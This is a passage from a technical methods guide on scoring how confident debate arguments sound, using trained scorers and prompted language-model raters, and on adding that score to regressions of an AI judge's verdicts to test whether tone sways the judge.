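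The converted correlation of 0.57 is only a rough guide, because a squared error of 0.87 could go with a correlation as low as 0.36 if the scorer's predictions stayed close to the average. An analyst choosing a scorer for a verdict regression should check its correlation with human ratings on similar texts as well as its squared error.

### When both debaters sound sure

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested their scorer, the GPT-4o model fine-tuned on rounded ratings, against a survey of 467 people in the United States. GPT-4 wrote explanations of why political statements were true or false. GPT-4o then rewrote each explanation twice at about the same length, once in the style of a confident chief executive and once as if discussing an unfamiliar topic. Each person rated four explanations from 0 to 10.

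Across all the explanations, the predicted and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.593. The correlation was much lower within each version, at 0.048 for the least assertive, 0.400 for the originals and 0.372 for the most assertive.

A drop like this is expected when texts become more alike, an effect known as restriction of range. Height predicts success at basketball quite well among all adults but much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall. Similarly, a scorer's errors stay about the same size while the real differences between texts shrink, so the errors make up more of the variation in its scores.

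A standard formula gives the expected drop, if the relationship is a straight line and the errors are equally large everywhere. Here u is the spread of the scores in the narrow group divided by their spread in the full group:

> narrow correlation = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If the full-range correlation is 0.593 and a band has half the original spread, the expected correlation within that band is 0.35. Restriction of range could therefore account for most or all of the drop in the medium and high bands. It is unlikely to explain the drop in the low band, where the spread would have to be about a fifteenth of the original. The p-values imply only about 82 explanations per band, so the true correlation in the low band could be as high as 0.26, but even that would require the spread to fall to roughly a third. The scorer probably does have trouble telling heavily hedged texts apart.

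Accuracy in the high band matters most for debate, because models that are trying to win will often both sound sure. Suppose the true confidence levels of arguments A and B are 8.0 and 8.5, and the scorer is typically off by about 1 point on each. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the error in the difference is typically about 1.4 points, almost three times the real gap, and the scorer will rate the wrong side as more confident in about 36% of such debates. If the true levels were 4 and 9, it would almost never make this mistake.

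Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in scorers built on BERT, the family of small models that includes SciBERT. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, they tested these scorers, including Pei and Jurgens's, on texts whose certainty they had changed. The scorers gave uniformly high scores and often failed to separate moderately certain texts from highly certain ones. A prompted model that compared two texts directly came closer to the human consensus than a trained classifier did.

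People find close comparisons hard too. Raters agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25) when Belem and colleagues asked them which of two versions of the same sentence sounded more certain. Readers may also disagree about some of the small differences between confident debaters.

Broad categories make the problem worse. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes classifiers that sort answers into weak, moderate and strong certainty. It counts ratings of 6 and 7 out of 7 as strong, so debaters rated 6 and 7 would get the same label, and the verdict regression could not account for the difference between them.

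*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.884 between a prompted model's scores and human ratings on short texts. A scorer with that correlation could still do much worse when scoring two confident debaters, so a high correlation is not enough to recommend a scorer. The best check is to collect ratings for both sides of some real debates and see whether the scorer predicts the difference between the two sides' ratings.

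### A scorer for short answers

More ratings can make a scorer more accurate, at least on simple texts. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four language models write answers to factual questions at five levels of confidence, from certainty to refusal. They sampled 10,000 answers and asked five people to rate each answer's confidence from 0 to 100, ignoring whether the answer was correct. They then trained DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, to score a sentence's confidence.

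The small model's mean squared error was 50.68, so its typical error was about 7 points out of 100. GPT-5, which received a short prompt and no training, had a mean squared error of 183.23, or a typical error of about 13.5 points. The small model also scored a set of answers in just over a second, compared with about 11 minutes for GPT-5.

The test was easier than it appears from these figures. For each of the five levels, the researchers discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from that level's average, and tested the scorer only on sentences with at least three ratings left. This removed the sentences that people disagreed about most and pulled the remaining targets towards five typical values, so a scorer that only recognised a sentence's level would already be close to the right answer. The small model was also trained on ratings filtered the same way, so it could learn those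 typical values, while GPT-5 had no chance to learn them.

Only 64 of the 1,622 test sentences were at the high-confidence level. Each test sentence also gave only one answer, such as someone's age or the date of a paper. A debate argument makes several claims, some of them about the opponent, and training on short answers does not teach a scorer which ones matter.

### Whether one number is enough

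All of these scorers reduce a text's confidence to a single number or category. In *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, Tsujimura and Tagade (2025) suggest that assertiveness has at least two parts. They fine-tuned a 1B Llama model on 645 of Ghafouri and colleagues' texts and examined its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The most assertive texts fell into two clusters, one containing emotional appeals and the other relying on evidence, statistics and facts.

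The researchers then removed the activation pattern associated with each cluster. Removing the emotional pattern worsened the model's predictions for most kinds of text, while removing the logical pattern mainly affected the assertive texts in the logical cluster.

This is weak evidence. Only 25 texts counted as highly assertive, and the labels "emotional" and "logical" came from ChatGPT's summaries of those texts. The model's average error on held-out sources was 1.94, far higher than the error from giving every text the average rating, so its scores are a poor guide to how readers perceive confidence. The study also didn't test whether judges respond differently to the two kinds of text.

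The distinction between calm certainty and outrage would still matter if judges responded to them differently. In the backup dispute, "We know that the file was never completed" and "It is outrageous to pretend that the backup finished!" might both get a 9 for assertiveness. Suppose calm certainty adds 0.6 to a side's log-odds of winning and outrage adds nothing. If the two styles are equally common, a regression with a single score will estimate an effect of about 0.3 for both. Correcting with that estimate would remove only half of the bias towards calm certainty and would penalise outraged debaters for an advantage they did not have.

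The logical component raises a different problem because judges are supposed to reward evidence and statistics. Ghafouri and colleagues defined assertiveness for their coders as how "strongly and confidently" a text presents its arguments. Coders could reasonably have rated an argument as more assertive because it was well supported. If they did, adjusting for the score would remove some of the effect of good evidence along with the effect of tone.

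An analyst can check for both problems by having people rate a sample of debates separately for certainty, emotional force and quality of evidence. If certainty and emotional force nearly always rise and fall together, one score is enough. Otherwise, a separate scorer for each is worth training, although the regression will need more debates to estimate two effects. If the certainty ratings closely follow the quality of evidence even among arguments with equally firm wording, the raters need clearer instructions before anyone trains a model on their ratings.

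## Asking a language model to rate how confident an argument sounds

An analyst can also ask a general-purpose language model to rate how confident each argument sounds. This needs no training data, and the model can handle negations, quotations and side points that a word list would misread. Prompted models made larger errors than a trained scorer on short answers, though not on every kind of text. Their main weakness is that a model's assessment of whether an argument is right or well made may affect its rating of how confident the argument sounds.

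### Writing the prompt

A rating prompt needs a question, a scale, an instruction to ignore whether the claims are true, and a few examples that people have already rated. For the backup dispute, it might read:

> How sure does the author of this text sound? Answer with one number from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (completely sure). Judge only the wording and tone. Ignore whether the claims are true and whether the evidence supports them. For comparison, here are some texts with the scores that readers gave them: [rated examples]

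Both ends of the scale need a definition, because models can read it backwards. Some models did so in early tests for *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), which asked models to turn probability words into numbers.

The rated examples, or anchors, tie the scores to how people judge confidence. When Tao, Yeh and colleagues collected human ratings of short answers, they showed people a sentence with "There's no doubt" scored at 100, one with "I believe" at 60, one with "It might have been" at 30 and a refusal to answer at 0. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its scale from a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". For debates, real arguments would make better anchors, and including several that people rated between 80 and 100 would help the rater distinguish between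 two confident debaters.

An author can sound sure of one claim and unsure of another in the same argument, so the analyst may prefer to ask about a single claim, such as how sure the author sounds that the backup finished before the power cut. The rater should then give little weight to a hedge about something else, such as flickering lights. But naming the claim draws the rater's attention to whether it is true.

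Averaging scores from several raters is better than using one rater, because it reduces errors that differ between them. If three raters each have a typical error of 12 points and their errors are independent, their average will have a typical error of about 7. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the raters share, however many there are.

### Asking about tone or about truth

"How sure does the author sound?" and "What is the probability that this statement is true?" are different questions, and a rater that uses its own knowledge is answering the second. For the statement "The Great Wall of China is definitely visible from the Moon," the answer to the first question is close to 100 because the author sounds completely sure, but the answer to the second is close to 0 because the claim is false. The two questions do get similar answers for some statements, such as a hedged claim about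 a stranger's pets.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues tested two prompts against their human ratings. With the tone prompt, the model rated the confidence expressed in a sentence's tone. With the truth prompt, taken from earlier research, it rated how likely an assertion was to be true, judging only from the answer provided. GPT-5-mini's mean squared error was 192 with the tone prompt, a typical error of about 14 points out of 100, and 385 with the truth prompt, or about 20 points. For GPT-5, the mean squared errors were 183 and 278.

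The prompts also differed in other ways. The truth prompt had worked examples, one of which gave a refusal to answer the maximum score, whereas people gave refusals 0. Only 11 of the 1,622 test sentences were refusals, so this mistake could add at most about 68 to the mean squared error. That is roughly a third of the gap for GPT-5-mini but most of the gap for GPT-5. The comparison still favors the tone question but doesn't show how much of the difference came from the wording.

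Badly chosen anchors can lead a rater to score how likely an answer is to be true instead of how confident it sounds. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) asked a rater how certain another model was of its answer. One of their anchors, scored 0.5, places an event in either the first or the second episode of a television season. Another, scored 0.6, begins with "I'm not really sure about this" and then names an episode. These scores are in the wrong order for tone, because the first speaker sounds quite sure that it was one of the two. The 0.5 makes sense only as the probability that each of the two episodes is the right one.

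### When the rater knows the answer

Asking about the author's confidence doesn't entirely keep out the rater's own beliefs. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave people and ten language models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets". Each sentence contained one of 14 expressions, such as "almost certain", "possible" and "highly unlikely". They asked how probable the statement was from the speaker's perspective, on a scale from 0 to 100.

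The researchers began with 60 statements that no reader could check, like the one about the pets, and used the answers of 94 people as the reference. Seven of the ten models agreed with the group more often than individual people did, so most of the models interpreted the expressions well.

The study then used 60 statements from easy trivia questions, half of them true and half false. In one pair, the true statement named Mercury as the nearest planet to the Sun and the false one named Mars. When Maria says "likely", she expresses the same confidence whether or not the statement is true, so the word should get the same rating in both versions. However, the six best models rated the same expressions 7.0 points lower on average when the statement was false. People's ratings shifted much less.

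On 400 more statements from school science, all but one model showed the effect, with gaps from 5.9 to 17.3 points. The gap remained when the researchers used the full range of the model's likely answers instead of only its most probable number, at 11.4 points for GPT-4o and 27.9 for ChatGPT. It also varied by expression, reaching 49.5 points for "possible" but about 5.7 for "uncertain".

A shift of 7 points is large enough to matter. Tao, Yeh and colleagues gave their raters instructions that place "I believe" and "It might have been" 30 points apart, so the 7 points a false claim loses are about a quarter of that distance. Averaging the ratings of several models would not remove the shift, since they all tend to err in the same direction.

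All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Two later studies build on this research but don't compare true and false statements. Tao, Dong and colleagues reused the sentence format with Llama 4 Maverick, but only for statements that nobody could check. Petridis and colleagues tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on probability words on their own. The models ranked the words in the same order as people do, but usually gave them higher numbers. For example, "possible" averaged about 51, compared with 37 for people. Current models clearly understand hedges, but these results don't show how much the models' beliefs still shift their ratings. Newer models may be better at separating the speaker's view from their own, but they also know more, so they have more beliefs that could affect the score.

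The risk that a rater's knowledge of the right answer will affect its confidence ratings depends on why the judge knows less than the debaters. In the backup dispute, a rater can't tell who is right without the server log, so the analyst only has to keep the log and the correct answer out of the prompt. When a strong model debates itself about mathematics and a weaker model judges, a strong rater may well spot the mistake. The analyst would probably want a strong rater because it reads better, but a weaker one might be safer in this case.

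### Swapping the facts and masking the claim

To test whether a claim's truth affects a rater's confidence scores, the analyst can write pairs of sentences with identical confidence markers, one true and one false, about facts the rater is sure to get right. "I think Mercury is the nearest planet to the Sun" and "I think Mars is the nearest planet to the Sun" should get the same score. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average difference over 100 pairs has a standard error of 1 point, so an average shift of 7 points would be obvious.

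Invented pairs don't show whether the problem occurs in the actual debates. For that, the analyst can mask the claims, replacing the content of each argument with placeholders but leaving the markers alone. Argument A becomes:

> I think X happened before Y. According to the source, it happened at about T, perhaps fifteen minutes before Z.

The rater scores both versions of every argument, and the analyst subtracts the masked version's score from the original's. If the average difference is higher for the correct side, the rater's knowledge may be affecting its scores. This isn't proof, because debaters on the correct side may have more precise details, which can make a text sound surer to anyone. Having people rate a sample of both versions would help distinguish these explanations. If their differences follow the same pattern, the rater is probably responding to the text as a human reader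 would.

Another possible remedy is to use the masked scores in the regression, but they won't reflect some real differences in tone. For example, "The power cut wrecked the backup" and "The power cut affected the backup" may both become "X affected Y", even though "wrecked" sounds more forceful. If a language model does the masking, someone should check that it hasn't removed or softened any hedges.

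### When the rater marks down bad arguments

A rater can also confuse confidence with quality, even when it cannot tell whether the claim is true. The clearest evidence is the main experiment by Tao, Dong and colleagues, who had 80 models answer difficult multiple-choice questions, explain each answer briefly and hedge where they were unsure. Llama 4 Maverick then read each question and answer and rated how certain the answering model was.

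The researchers measured how well these ratings separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. On average across the 80 models, the ratings did better than the answering models' own numerical confidence or the probabilities those models assigned to their words.

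Some of the best results came from very weak models. Qwen3-0.6B got only a quarter of the questions right, and its own confidence numbers were nearly useless, at 0.526. The rater's scores for its answers reached 0.763, higher than the 0.705 for the much larger Qwen3-32B. The researchers found that small models often ignored the instructions or gave no sign of how sure they were. The rater scored such answers as uncertain, and many of them were also wrong, so its scores partly measured the quality of the answers.

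The rater's own knowledge may also have contributed. Llama 4 Maverick answers about 79% of these questions correctly by itself, so it could have recognized many of the wrong answers, but the study doesn't test this.

Tao, Dong and colleagues checked their rater, but their test could not have revealed either problem. They combined 13 hedging expressions with 30 names and 20 everyday statements, and the ratings rose steadily with the strength of the expression. The sentences were all well formed and impossible to verify, and the prompt differed from the one in the main experiment. They acknowledge that the check was small and that the rater's reliability in other settings is unclear.

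This kind of contamination makes the scores look more useful in a study of whether confidence predicts correctness. It is harmful in a verdict regression, as it would be in a classifier's training ratings.

One check is to weaken an argument's reasoning without changing its confidence markers. In argument A, the backup *ended* at about 02:40, according to the log. Changing "ended" to "started" leaves every hedge in place, but the evidence no longer supports the claim that the backup finished in time. If scores fall across a set of such pairs, they reflect the quality of the reasoning. People should rate some of the pairs too, because a poorly reasoned argument may also sound less confident to them.

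### Three raters and a distribution

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) replace the single score with a distribution. They wanted to rewrite models' answers so that the wording matched how likely each answer was to be right, so they needed to know how confident different expressions sound.

Language models generated a list of expressions, from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt". For each expression, a model wrote 20 sentences that worked it into a statement nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home". Three small open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) then rated every sentence three times, for up to 180 scores per expression. The prompt included an instruction to judge only the wording, along with human ratings of various expressions as anchors.

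The researchers fitted a Beta distribution to each expression's scores. This is a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α / (α + β), and the sum α + β, called the concentration, measures how tightly the scores cluster around that mean. For a complete answer, which gets only nine scores (three from each rater), they usually calculate the concentration directly:

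> α + β = mean × (1 − mean) / variance − 1

Suppose two arguments have the same mean score of 0.6. If the first argument's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, its concentration is 0.24 / 0.01 − 1 = 23. If the second's have a standard deviation of 0.2, its concentration is 0.24 / 0.04 − 1 = 5. Reporting only the mean would hide that the raters agreed much less about the second argument. An analyst could send arguments with widely spread scores to human raters, or use the spread as a first indication of how noisy the scores are.

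The spread isn't the same as disagreement among human readers, though, because three ratings from one model are not three independent opinions. The models in the study by Belem, Kelly and colleagues also gave less varied answers than people did. The curve can also have the wrong shape. According to earlier research that Petridis and colleagues cite, people tend to read "possible" as either close to 0% or close to 50%. A Beta distribution can have two peaks only at 0% and 100%, so it can't match that pattern.

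The average of the three raters' scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ratings that Tao, Yeh and colleagues collected. That is good, but the anchors in the prompt came from the same collection, so agreement may be lower on other texts, such as debate arguments.

The prompt causes a further difficulty for debates because Yeh and colleagues told the raters that a sentence with no hedging should score towards 100. "The power cut interrupted the backup" will then score about as high as "The power cut undoubtedly interrupted the backup", so the scores will barely reflect the booster "undoubtedly". An analyst measuring the effect of boosters should leave out that instruction and include anchors for both plain and emphatic assertions.

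Small raters also need to be tested individually. Petridis and colleagues gave models a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number the word stood for. A model that answered 50 every time would be off by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5, but Llama 3 8B was off by 27.7 and Mistral 7B by 27.0. These two small models are closely related to two of the three raters that Yeh and colleagues used. The anchors may have made up for this weakness, as the correlation of 0.85 suggests, but an average can hide one rater that adds only noise.

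### When the rater and the judge are related

Models from the same family learn from similar data and may share biases and errors. Suppose the judge and the rater both favor arguments set out in numbered steps. The rater gives those arguments higher confidence scores, and the judge gives them more wins. The regression will then estimate a positive effect of confidence on wins, even if tone had no effect on the judge. A shared false belief could produce the same result.

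The two rating studies don't test for this, although their raters did rate some of their own answers. Llama 4 Maverick was one of the 80 models whose answers it rated, and all three raters in Yeh and colleagues' study also wrote some of the answers. In a debate, the analyst should if possible choose a rater from a different model family than the judge and the debaters.

To check whether shared habits matter, the analyst can take one judge and one rater from each of two model families and fit a separate regression for each of the four judge-rater pairs. Shared habits will produce a larger weight on confidence when the rater and judge come from the same family, whereas a more accurate rater will tend to produce a larger weight for both judges.

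### When the ratings drift

The same text can get a different score when the prompt, the context or the model changes. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human readings of some probability words in English but diverged from them when the prompts mentioned gendered roles or were in Chinese.

Asking for reasons can also change the ratings. When Petridis and colleagues asked for a short explanation with each number, most models became more consistent with themselves but differed more from one another. A few made large errors. GPT-5.4-nano sometimes gave "impossible" a probability of 50%, and once 90%. Another small model gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it was estimating how likely anyone was to type the prompt. An analyst who wants explanations should read a sample of them.

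A provider can change the model behind a name, and the analyst may not notice. The safest course is to use a model with downloadable weights, record the exact version and prompt, and score both sides of every debate in the same run. It also helps to keep about a hundred arguments with human ratings, rescore them after any change, and try a few paraphrases of the prompt on them.

If these scores all rise by the same amount, the difference between the two sides stays the same. If they spread out evenly, each point represents a smaller difference in confidence, and the analyst can rescale them. If the arguments' ranking changes, the new scores are measuring something different, and the analyst shouldn't combine them with the old ones.

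## Turning scores into a covariate and fitting the verdict regression

A scorer may rate every sentence in a debate, but the verdict regression uses a single confidence number per debate. The analyst gets this number by combining the scores within each argument and then subtracting one side's combined score from the other's. Both steps affect what the regression estimates.

### Combining scores within an argument

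Suppose that both sides of the backup dispute agree that the backup ran badly but disagree about how it ended.

> **Argument C.** The backup may have started late. It possibly paused once. The disk was perhaps slow. But it undoubtedly finished before the power cut.

> **Argument D.** The backup started late. It paused once. The disk was slow. The power cut probably interrupted it.

A rater might give 40 out of 100 to each hedged sentence in C and 95 to C's last sentence, and give 85 to each plain sentence in D and 65 to D's last sentence. Three reasonable ways of combining these scores would then give conflicting answers about which side sounds more confident.

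| Method | Argument C | Argument D | Surer side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosters minus hedges, per 100 words | −8.7 | −5.9 | D |
| Mean of the sentence scores | 54 | 80 | D |
| Score of the central claim only | 95 | 65 | C |

The central claim's score is usually the best covariate, because the verdict is about that claim. A mean over all sentences gives "The disk was slow" as much weight as the conclusion. But a score from one sentence is noisier, because averaging over sentences reduces random error, as averaging over raters does.

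Research on whether models' wording matches their confidence has used several of these methods. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) replaced a yes-or-no label for hedging with a score for how decisive each assertion sounds. Gani and colleagues scored each step of a model's reasoning as a whole and averaged the steps, because they were studying the reasoning process rather than the facts it mentioned. Scoring assertions is better suited to debates, because a debate verdict depends on a particular assertion.

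An analyst who suspects that the rest of the argument also matters can enter two covariates, the central claim's score and the mean score of the other sentences. The analyst should choose the method before looking at the verdicts, because trying all three and keeping the one with the largest effect would exaggerate the judge's response to confidence.

The score should also cover only what the judge had read when it decided. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied votes in a French arena where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. In 11.2% of cases the conversation continued after the vote, so they removed the later turns before measuring anything.

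### Subtracting one side's score from the other's

The confidence difference, ΔC, is side A's score minus side B's. Subtracting cancels anything that raises or lowers both scores equally, but it makes ΔC less reliable than the individual scores when the two sides' scores are positively correlated.

Let ρ be the reliability of each argument's score, which is the share of its variance that reflects real differences in confidence. Let r be the correlation between the two sides' scores across debates. If each side's scores have a variance of 1, the errors in each have a variance of 1 − ρ. Independent errors add up when one score is subtracted from the other, but the real differences partly cancel:

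> total variance of ΔC = 2 × (1 − r)
>
> error variance of ΔC = 2 × (1 − ρ)
>
> reliability of ΔC = 1 − (1 − ρ) / (1 − r) = (ρ − r) / (1 − r)

With ρ = 0.8 and r = 0.5, the reliability of the difference is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. It falls to 0.33 if r rises to 0.7, and stays at 0.8 if r is 0. The correlation r is likely to be high when the same model argues both sides, since both arguments then share a subject and a style.

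The same problem occurs in psychology. *The reliability paradox* explains that researchers often subtract a person's baseline performance from their score on a harder task, which removes much of the variation between people but leaves the measurement error. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives a version of the formula for two scores with different reliabilities and notes that a difference score can still be reliable if the real differences are large compared with the errors.

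The formula also assumes that errors on the two sides are independent. Shared errors cancel in ΔC, which is a good reason to have the same rater score both sides. In the example with ρ = 0.8 and r = 0.5, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors would raise the reliability of ΔC from 0.6 to 0.8.

Finally, the analyst has to choose a scale. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, adjust an automatic leaderboard for answer length by dividing the difference between two answers' lengths by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens then counts for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. This formula doesn't work for confidence scores that can be negative. The original arguments A and B scored −3.8 and 0 on the short word list, so A would get −3.8 / −3.8 = 1, the value for the largest possible lead, even though A sounded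 less sure. It is safer to divide ΔC by its standard deviation across debates, so that one unit is a typical gap between the two sides.

### Writing the regression

The verdict regression is:

> log-odds that side A wins = α + β_Q × ΔQ + β_C × ΔC

Side A is the side the judge sees first, and α is the position effect, the advantage or disadvantage of coming first. ΔQ is the difference in quality between the arguments. If the analyst knows the right answer, ΔQ can be +1 when side A is right and −1 when side B is right. β_Q and β_C are the weights on quality and confidence.

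Suppose the analyst estimates α = 0.2, β_Q = 0.8 and β_C = 0.5. In one debate, side A is right but sounds one standard deviation less sure than side B. Its log-odds of winning are 0.2 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.5, a 62% chance. Removing the confidence term raises the log-odds to 1.0 and the chance to 73%. These are probabilities over many similar debates, so the analyst can't infer from them whether tone decided this verdict.

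Estimating β_C takes a fair number of debates. In a roughly even contest, the standard error of the estimate with n independent debates is at least about 2 / √n. With 400 debates that is 0.1, so an effect of 0.1 would be hard to tell from zero. Judging each debate twice, with the sides in both orders, helps estimate α, but the two verdicts share the same arguments and don't count as independent debates. The analyst should therefore calculate standard errors by resampling whole debates, or whole questions if several debates share one.

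This regression extends a method that leaderboards already use. The Bradley–Terry model gives every competitor a strength, and the difference between two strengths is the log-odds that one beats the other. Li and colleagues added terms for length, headers, bold type and lists to a Bradley–Terry model of a language-model judge's verdicts. Without these terms, telling Llama 3.1 70B to answer in as much detail as possible raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. Including them removed the advantage, with the detailed version scoring 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7.

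In the same tests, telling the model to use as much formatting as possible barely changed its unadjusted score, which was 44.9, but its adjusted score was only 34.9. The heavily formatted answers may have been worse, but the adjustment may also have removed an advantage they never had, because each style weight is an average over many models. A single β_C could overcorrect some debaters in the same way.

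Style weights also differ between settings. Arena.ai's published 2024 weight for list items on its leaderboard was 0.031. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated a weight of 0.294 for the same feature in their own arena, where people also voted. An analyst should therefore estimate β_C from the judge and debates at hand instead of borrowing it from another study.

Confidence needs to go into the regression together with length and formatting, because the estimated effect of one feature can include the effects of omitted features that occur with it. In the French arena, one standard deviation more bold type was associated with 27.0% higher odds of winning when Zilinskas and colleagues fitted it without the other formatting features, and 19.0% when they included them. The figure was 11.0% after they added length and language features, on a slightly smaller set of votes.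 Emphatic debaters may well use bold type and boosters together, so if the regression omits bold type, the estimated effect of confidence could include the effect of bold type.

Adjusting for a covariate can also remove real differences in quality. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that a longer answer, for example, may be more complete. Their full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models at least ten places in the ranking, but comparisons with outside benchmarks didn't show that the adjusted ranking measured ability any better. They recommend publishing both rankings, and an analyst of debates could likewise report win rates with and without the confidence adjustment.

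### Separate terms for hedges and boosters

When we use a single confidence score, we assume that if hedges hurt a debater, boosters help. If the judge prefers plain statements to both, as in some experiments, the score's regression weight can be badly misleading.

Suppose that a hedged argument loses 0.6 in log-odds compared with a plain one, and a boosted argument loses 0.4. The analyst scores hedged arguments −1, plain ones 0 and boosted ones +1, and the three kinds are equally common. The best-fitting weight on this score is then only about 0.1, which would make the judge appear to favor confidence slightly. Adjusting for it would subtract another 0.1 from boosted arguments, which the judge had already penalized.

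Separate terms solve this problem:

> log-odds that side A wins = α + β_Q × ΔQ + β_H × ΔH + β_B × ΔB

ΔH and ΔB are the differences between the two sides in hedges and boosters per 100 words. Plain assertion is the baseline, so a judge that prefers plain statements will have negative weights on both. If β_H and β_B are about the same size with opposite signs, a single score is enough.

A rater's score from 0 to 100 doesn't separate hedges from boosters, but the analyst can still fit a curved effect of confidence by adding the difference of the squared scores, C_A² − C_B², to the regression. The squared difference, (C_A − C_B)², wouldn't work because it is the same whichever side is surer, so it can't show which side benefits.

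Other evidence supports giving plain statements their own category. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* ranks markers by how confident a model is when it uses them, measured by how rarely repeated answers contradict the first. For Qwen3-32B, the rankings from different datasets had an average correlation of 0.88, which fell to 0.27 when the researchers left out sentences with no marker. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 0.86 to 0.39, though for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B it hardly changed. Much of the apparent consistency therefore came from the contrast between marked and unmarked sentences. However, the study examines how models use markers, not how judges respond to them.

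### Testing for overweighting

A positive β_C shows that the judge responds to confidence but not that it responds too much. To find out, the analyst can fit two regressions with the same covariates, one predicting the verdict and the other predicting which side is right. With ΔE for the difference in how good the two sides' evidence looks, they are:

> log-odds that side A wins = a + w_C × ΔC + w_E × ΔE
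>
> log-odds that side A is right = b + t_C × ΔC + t_E × ΔE

The truth difference ΔQ is no longer a covariate, because the second regression predicts it and the judge has no access to it. The weights t_C and t_E measure how useful each feature is as evidence, and w_C and w_E measure how much the judge relies on it.

This approach comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model of the 1950s. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies the model to decisions by organizations and language models, and describes a judgment as a weighted sum of visible cues. Researchers compare the weight a judge gives each cue with how well that cue predicts the outcome, and studies of human judges have found systematic mismatches.

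Comparing w_C directly with t_C isn't always fair. Consider a judge that uses every cue correctly and always picks the likelier side. If the evidence makes side A 60% likely to be right, this judge picks A every time, and all its weights will be larger than those in the truth regression. It is more decisive but no more swayed by tone. One solution is to ask the judge for a probability instead of a verdict. Another is to compare confidence with evidence within each regression:

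| | Weight on confidence | Weight on evidence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting truth | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 to 8 |
| A decisive judge | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1 to 8 |
| A judge that overweights confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 to 2 |

If confidence has no value as evidence, t_C is zero and any positive w_C means the judge overweights confidence. The analyst can use the truth regression to check whether t_C is zero instead of assuming it.

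Asking the judge whether it notices tone can't replace these regressions. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave models conflicting reports from two sources with different records of accuracy, then swapped the records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no overall effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol identified it every time, and the swap completely reversed its choices. The study didn't vary expressed confidence, but a judge could similarly recognize a booster without being swayed by it, or be swayed while saying that tone doesn't matter.

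### How well markers predict accuracy

The truth regression needs data from the same kind of debate as the verdict regression, because how well a marker predicts a correct answer varies between question sets. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) measured this for seven models on seven question sets in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*. They defined a marker's confidence as the share of answers containing it that were correct. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers, 20 of them correct (64.5%). With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 79%.

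The markers were fairly informative when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. The gap between a marker's accuracy on training questions and the model's accuracy on test questions then averaged 8.17 percentage points. It rose to 17.73 points when the questions came from different datasets. A marker's accuracy typically varied across datasets by 23.43% of its average, so a marker that was right 70% of the time overall would typically be about 16 points higher or lower on a particular dataset.

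Even the order of the markers changed between datasets. The rankings had an average correlation of only 0.21, so a phrase that signaled a good answer on one dataset could signal a relatively poor one on another. The markers' accuracy mostly followed the difficulty of the dataset. More accurate models used markers more consistently, but this finding is tentative because it is based on only seven models.

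*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* repeated much of this analysis with 13 mostly newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used the markers to predict each model's internal confidence rather than its accuracy. Errors were again larger across datasets than within them for every model, though the difference was small for some. The average error rose from 0.08 to 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.11 to 0.26 for GPT-5.

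Both studies used question answering, not debate, and Liu, Zong and colleagues warn that markers alone can't capture the confidence of a long text. If an analyst estimates t_C on science questions and uses it to assess a judge of legal debates, the analyst could mistake a change in the markers' meaning for bias in the judge.

### When comparisons cannot reveal the effect

Without truth labels, a regression on the verdicts can't estimate β_C together with a free quality term for each argument. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is true however many comparisons the judge makes.

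With a quality term q for each argument, the regression becomes:

> log-odds that side A wins = α + q_A − q_B + β_C × (C_A − C_B)

Now choose any number δ. Add δ × C to the quality of every argument, where C is that argument's own confidence score, and subtract δ from β_C. The part of the formula after α becomes:

> (q_A + δC_A) − (q_B + δC_B) + (β_C − δ) × (C_A − C_B) = q_A − q_B + β_C × (C_A − C_B)

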